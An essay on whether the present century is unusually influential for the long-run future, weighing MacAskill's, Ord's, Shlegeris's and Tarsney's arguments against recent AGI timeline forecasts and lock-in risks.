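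One repair is to say that the expected future population is enormous, which allows for a real chance that it is small. But this changes the calculation, because the random-sample rule requires averaging the chance over all possible population sizes, and small populations then matter a great deal. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people alive now or later is at least:

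0.1 × 1 million / 7.7 billion ≈ 1 in 77,000

This is more than ten trillion times as high as one in a million trillion, but nearly all of it comes from the case in which nobody lives after us. It's easy to be among the most influential people still to come if there are hardly any others, so the higher figure doesn't show that anyone today has unusual power over a long future.

Toby Ord rejected the uniform starting point in a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 post in which MacAskill first set out the argument. Ord thinks the probability of extinction or permanent lock-in should decline over time, because either can happen only once and an early occurrence rules out later ones. He used a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If something has not happened in n periods, and nothing else is known about how likely it is, the chance that it happens in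 the next period is 1 / (n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for this century. But Ord prefers to count people rather than years. By his count, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different version of the rule.

MacAskill replied that the answer depends on when one starts counting, for example with the first humans or the first mammals. He also applied the rule to a world that will only ever contain three people. Their chances of being the most influential person add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be. Ord answered that the rule is meant for events that make later ones impossible, not for every superlative. That seems right, but a 5% chance of a decisive event this century doesn't mean there is a 5% chance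 that anyone can influence it. MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%, and called those numbers made up and unstable.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, thinks the argument is wrong about what is surprising. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, we are evidently among the first hundred billion, and the chance of that is one in ten trillion. Once someone accepts this, it isn't very surprising that early people have unusual influence, since a small population on one planet can die out and a civilisation spread across galaxies probably can't. Someone who finds the coincidence unbelievable should doubt that the future will be long, or suspect that they live in a simulation of the past, and neither conclusion is a reason to save money for people in the distant future.

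The practical decision also needs a much narrower comparison, because nobody can give money to people in the past, and a fund would be hard to keep going for more than about a thousand years. If the population stays roughly level, about a tenth of the people who live in the next thousand years will live in the next hundred. The random-sample rule then gives about a 1 in 10 chance that the most influential of them lives in that first century, before considering any evidence about AI or nuclear weapons. MacAskill accepts that this narrower claim is more plausible, though he still thinks it unlikely that people today can do the most good with a unit of resources. His concession seems to me to remove most of the force of the argument from a low starting probability.

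### Whether later people will know better

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a starting probability, is that people have become better able to influence the far future as knowledge has grown. He asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have tried to improve the far future directly or passed their money on to us. Such a person might have believed that witches could raise storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They knew nothing of most threats to human survival and could have done nothing about them. They probably also accepted slavery and the torture of heretics. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. Since knowledge should keep growing, people in the future will probably be more influential than we are.

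This is a better argument than the one from low priors, because it gives a reason for the conclusion. It also fits Parfit's hope that the study of ethics had only just begun. But MacAskill allows an important exception: people in 1600 may have been able to shape lasting values, for example through religious institutions. The American founders are another possible example. If values can become permanent, an ignorant generation may have more effect than a wise one that comes after those values are fixed.

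Mogensen objects that the argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count other lasting changes in values as direct spending. One natural definition counts anything done for the sake of the distant future as investment, but then people who care mainly about that future would never have to choose between the two. The trend also compares the wrong things, since a rise in the good that direct spending does each century is no reason to save if investment improves just as fast.

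Mogensen adds that the argument makes people today more influential than everyone before them. MacAskill's own random-sample rule would have made that seem very unlikely at the outset. If a few facts about science and history can establish it, then evidence can overcome the rule more easily than the first argument suggests.

### One planet and unusually fast growth

Present conditions are unusual in ways that could make people today more influential. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could end civilisation. The economy is tiny compared with what an interstellar civilisation might have, so a given sum is a larger share of the total than it would be then. A message can reach almost anyone within seconds but would take four years to reach the nearest star.

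Economic growth is also unusually fast and can't last. MacAskill calculates that 2% annual growth for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth brings new technologies sooner, including any that might decide the future. He considers this the best argument for Parfit's claim. Anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of exceptional growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls in the ten thousand years around the present.

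However, 10% spread evenly over those hundred centuries is only 0.1% per century. People may live on only one planet for thousands more years, and everyone who does will share the same advantages. Settling other planets would also do little to protect humanity from a hostile superintelligence, which Ord considers the largest single risk. These arguments are much stronger evidence that the present era is special than that the present decade is.

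### How long an effect has to last

Even people at an influential moment may achieve nothing permanent if later events undo their work. Tarsney models this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what people should do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on pandemic research, which would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.

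The benefit of the research lasts only until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. A later war might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. In either case, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the probability that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt), and the expected benefit is:

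p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival and v(t) is the value of civilisation in year t. Tarsney deliberately chooses a very low p. He assumes that humanity would raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to that goal for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If people stay on Earth and civilisation keeps producing about 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the research is worth 0.00012 years of healthy life for every year its effect lasts. The effect would have to last about 83 million years to match the health programmes, so the rate r of nullifying events must be below about 0.000000012 per year, or one in 83 million years. If civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, its value grows roughly with the cube of time, and the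 research is worth more than the health programmes as long as r is below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years.

Ordinary historical persistence isn't enough to meet these thresholds. An effect that halves every 300 years has an r of about 0.0023, which is 17 times too high even with space settlement. An institution that AI systems kept stable for millions of years might meet the easier threshold but could still fail the harder one.

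The results are sensitive to Tarsney's other assumptions. If $1 million bought a one in ten billion improvement in the chance of survival, and a civilisation confined to the solar system produced a hundred times as much value as today's, r would only have to be below about 0.006. Uncertainty strengthens the case for the far future further, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can dominate the average. In an example from Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, someone gives the space-settlement model a one in a thousand chance of being right. If it is right, they see a one in a thousand chance that the rate is no higher than one event in a million years, and a one in a million chance that stars each support at least 10²⁵ lives. The research is then over a hundred billion times better than the health programmes, because of a scenario with a probability of about one in a trillion.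 Many people doubt that anyone should make decisions that way.

Tarsney's rate r is constant, and he measures it from a thousand years in the future. He leaves open whether the next few decades are special. If a lock-in event this century made r fall sharply, an achievement just before the event would last much longer than the same achievement a century earlier.

### Is a third of the future at stake this century?

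In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If that value depended on three fair coins that counted equally, seeing the first one land would remove a third of the variance. MacAskill thinks most of the reduction will come from events such as one country becoming dominant, rather than from human extinction or AI systems taking power from people.

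The estimate doesn't formally contradict the earlier paper. Influentialness is how much good someone can do with a unit of resources, whereas variance can fall because of events that few people or nobody controls. The most influential people might also live later, for example when a small group divides up distant galaxies. The earlier paper left the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in out of its measure of influentialness and treated it as a separate reason to act early.

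But the two are hard to combine in practice. Suppose ten billion people share responsibility for the third of the future that this century settles, and a trillion trillion later people share responsibility for the rest. On average, each person today would be responsible for about 50 trillion times as much of the future as each later person. Someone who believed that could hardly still consider Parfit's claim very unlikely, unless they also thought people today had almost no idea how to use their influence.

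MacAskill has changed his mind about the evidence. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that reasoning from the details of a particular process had worked better than reasoning from long-run trends for predicting the spread of COVID-19, the price of solar power and progress in AI. He had not kept a formal score, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, did not share his views. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

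This is much stronger than an appeal to the general importance of the present, because anyone can measure spending on AI. The one-third estimate is still a personal judgement. MacAskill gives reasons to think lasting effects are likely, but no calculation that leads to a third rather than a tenth or a half.

### What AGI forecasts say about timing

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

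Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Part of this gap arises because the two sides forecast different events. AI could replace researchers years before robots replace plumbers, so the thirteen years between 2027 and 2040 don't measure how much the two sides disagree. But they also clearly disagree about the next two years.

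The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would rather keep than all their human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. The forecasts moved sharply in November, after METR estimated how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's wide range, much of the reason for that move disappears.

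Not long ago, other forecasters expected far less change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used answers from a forecasting tournament to estimate the chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer guide decisions. The answers implied a chance of only 0.05% to 0.7%. At 0.2% a year, the world would have an even chance of still looking mostly like today's in 350 years. The study assumed 2% a year, partly because the tournament questions covered only catastrophes and explosive economic growth.

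An AGI forecast suggests when some of the tools for entrenching power might become available, but lock-in would still require people to use them, and rival powers might prevent one another from doing so. AGI could therefore arrive in 2027 and leave the long-run future open for decades. The exact date also matters less to MacAskill's estimate than one might expect. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040, it arrives this century, and the chance of lock-in by 2100 depends mainly on what people do afterwards.

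The date matters much more for who makes the decisions. If AGI arrives in 2027, the governments and companies that respond to it will mostly be the ones that exist today, operating under current laws.

### A window that could close early

The chance to influence an outcome may end before anything looks permanent. In models of technology adoption, a small early lead can decide the winner while the losing technology still has many users. A government that expects to stay in power for only ten years may use them to secure another twenty. MacAskill suggests that during a period of rapid progress, leaders would have good reasons to build surveillance systems, such as preventing people from making biological weapons. Citizens might accept these systems as emergency measures and discover only later that they could no longer remove the people who ran the systems.

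Rapid change would also leave less time to notice a mistake. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined the technological progress of the last century happening in ten years, while people thought and organised at their usual speed. At that pace, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions during the actual thirteen-day crisis, thought a much shorter deadline would probably have led to more aggressive choices.

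A simple calculation shows when this danger outweighs the benefits of saving. Suppose savings earn 5% a year, but there is a chance h each year that the outcome they were meant to influence becomes permanent. If the money would otherwise be equally useful in any year, waiting a year multiplies its expected usefulness by:

1.05 × (1 − h)

Waiting is therefore better only if h is below about 4.8%. A one-third chance of lock-in favours saving if it is spread evenly over 75 years (about 0.5% a year), but favours spending if it is concentrated in five years (about 8% a year). Moving a forecast from 2040 to 2027 can therefore change what a donor should do, even if it hardly changes the chance of lock-in by 2100.

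Acting early is also risky, because people may work on the wrong thing. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might later learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. She would not be to blame for failing to predict this, but she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more. Early work that entrenches a bad rule could do much more harm than wasting a decade.

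Suppose a government has a 60% chance of choosing the right rule for AI today, and would have an 80% chance after ten years of research. If the choice is equally important whenever it is made, waiting is better as long as the chance of losing the opportunity in those ten years is below 25%:

0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6

Above that, the government should choose now, even though it knows it may well be wrong. It can reduce the harm from a mistake by adopting a rule that expires after a few years, or one that its successors can easily change. For example, a temporary limit on surveillance would leave later governments with choices that a permanent settlement would rule out.

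Some early work, such as training researchers or improving forecasts, is useful whichever problem turns out to matter most. Shlegeris distinguishes this kind of preparation for an event expected within a few decades from building up resources for billions of years without any particular plan. A fund that waits for centuries can help only if the future is still open by then. Training can help as long as the students finish in time, but if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, even a three-year doctorate started today would end too late.
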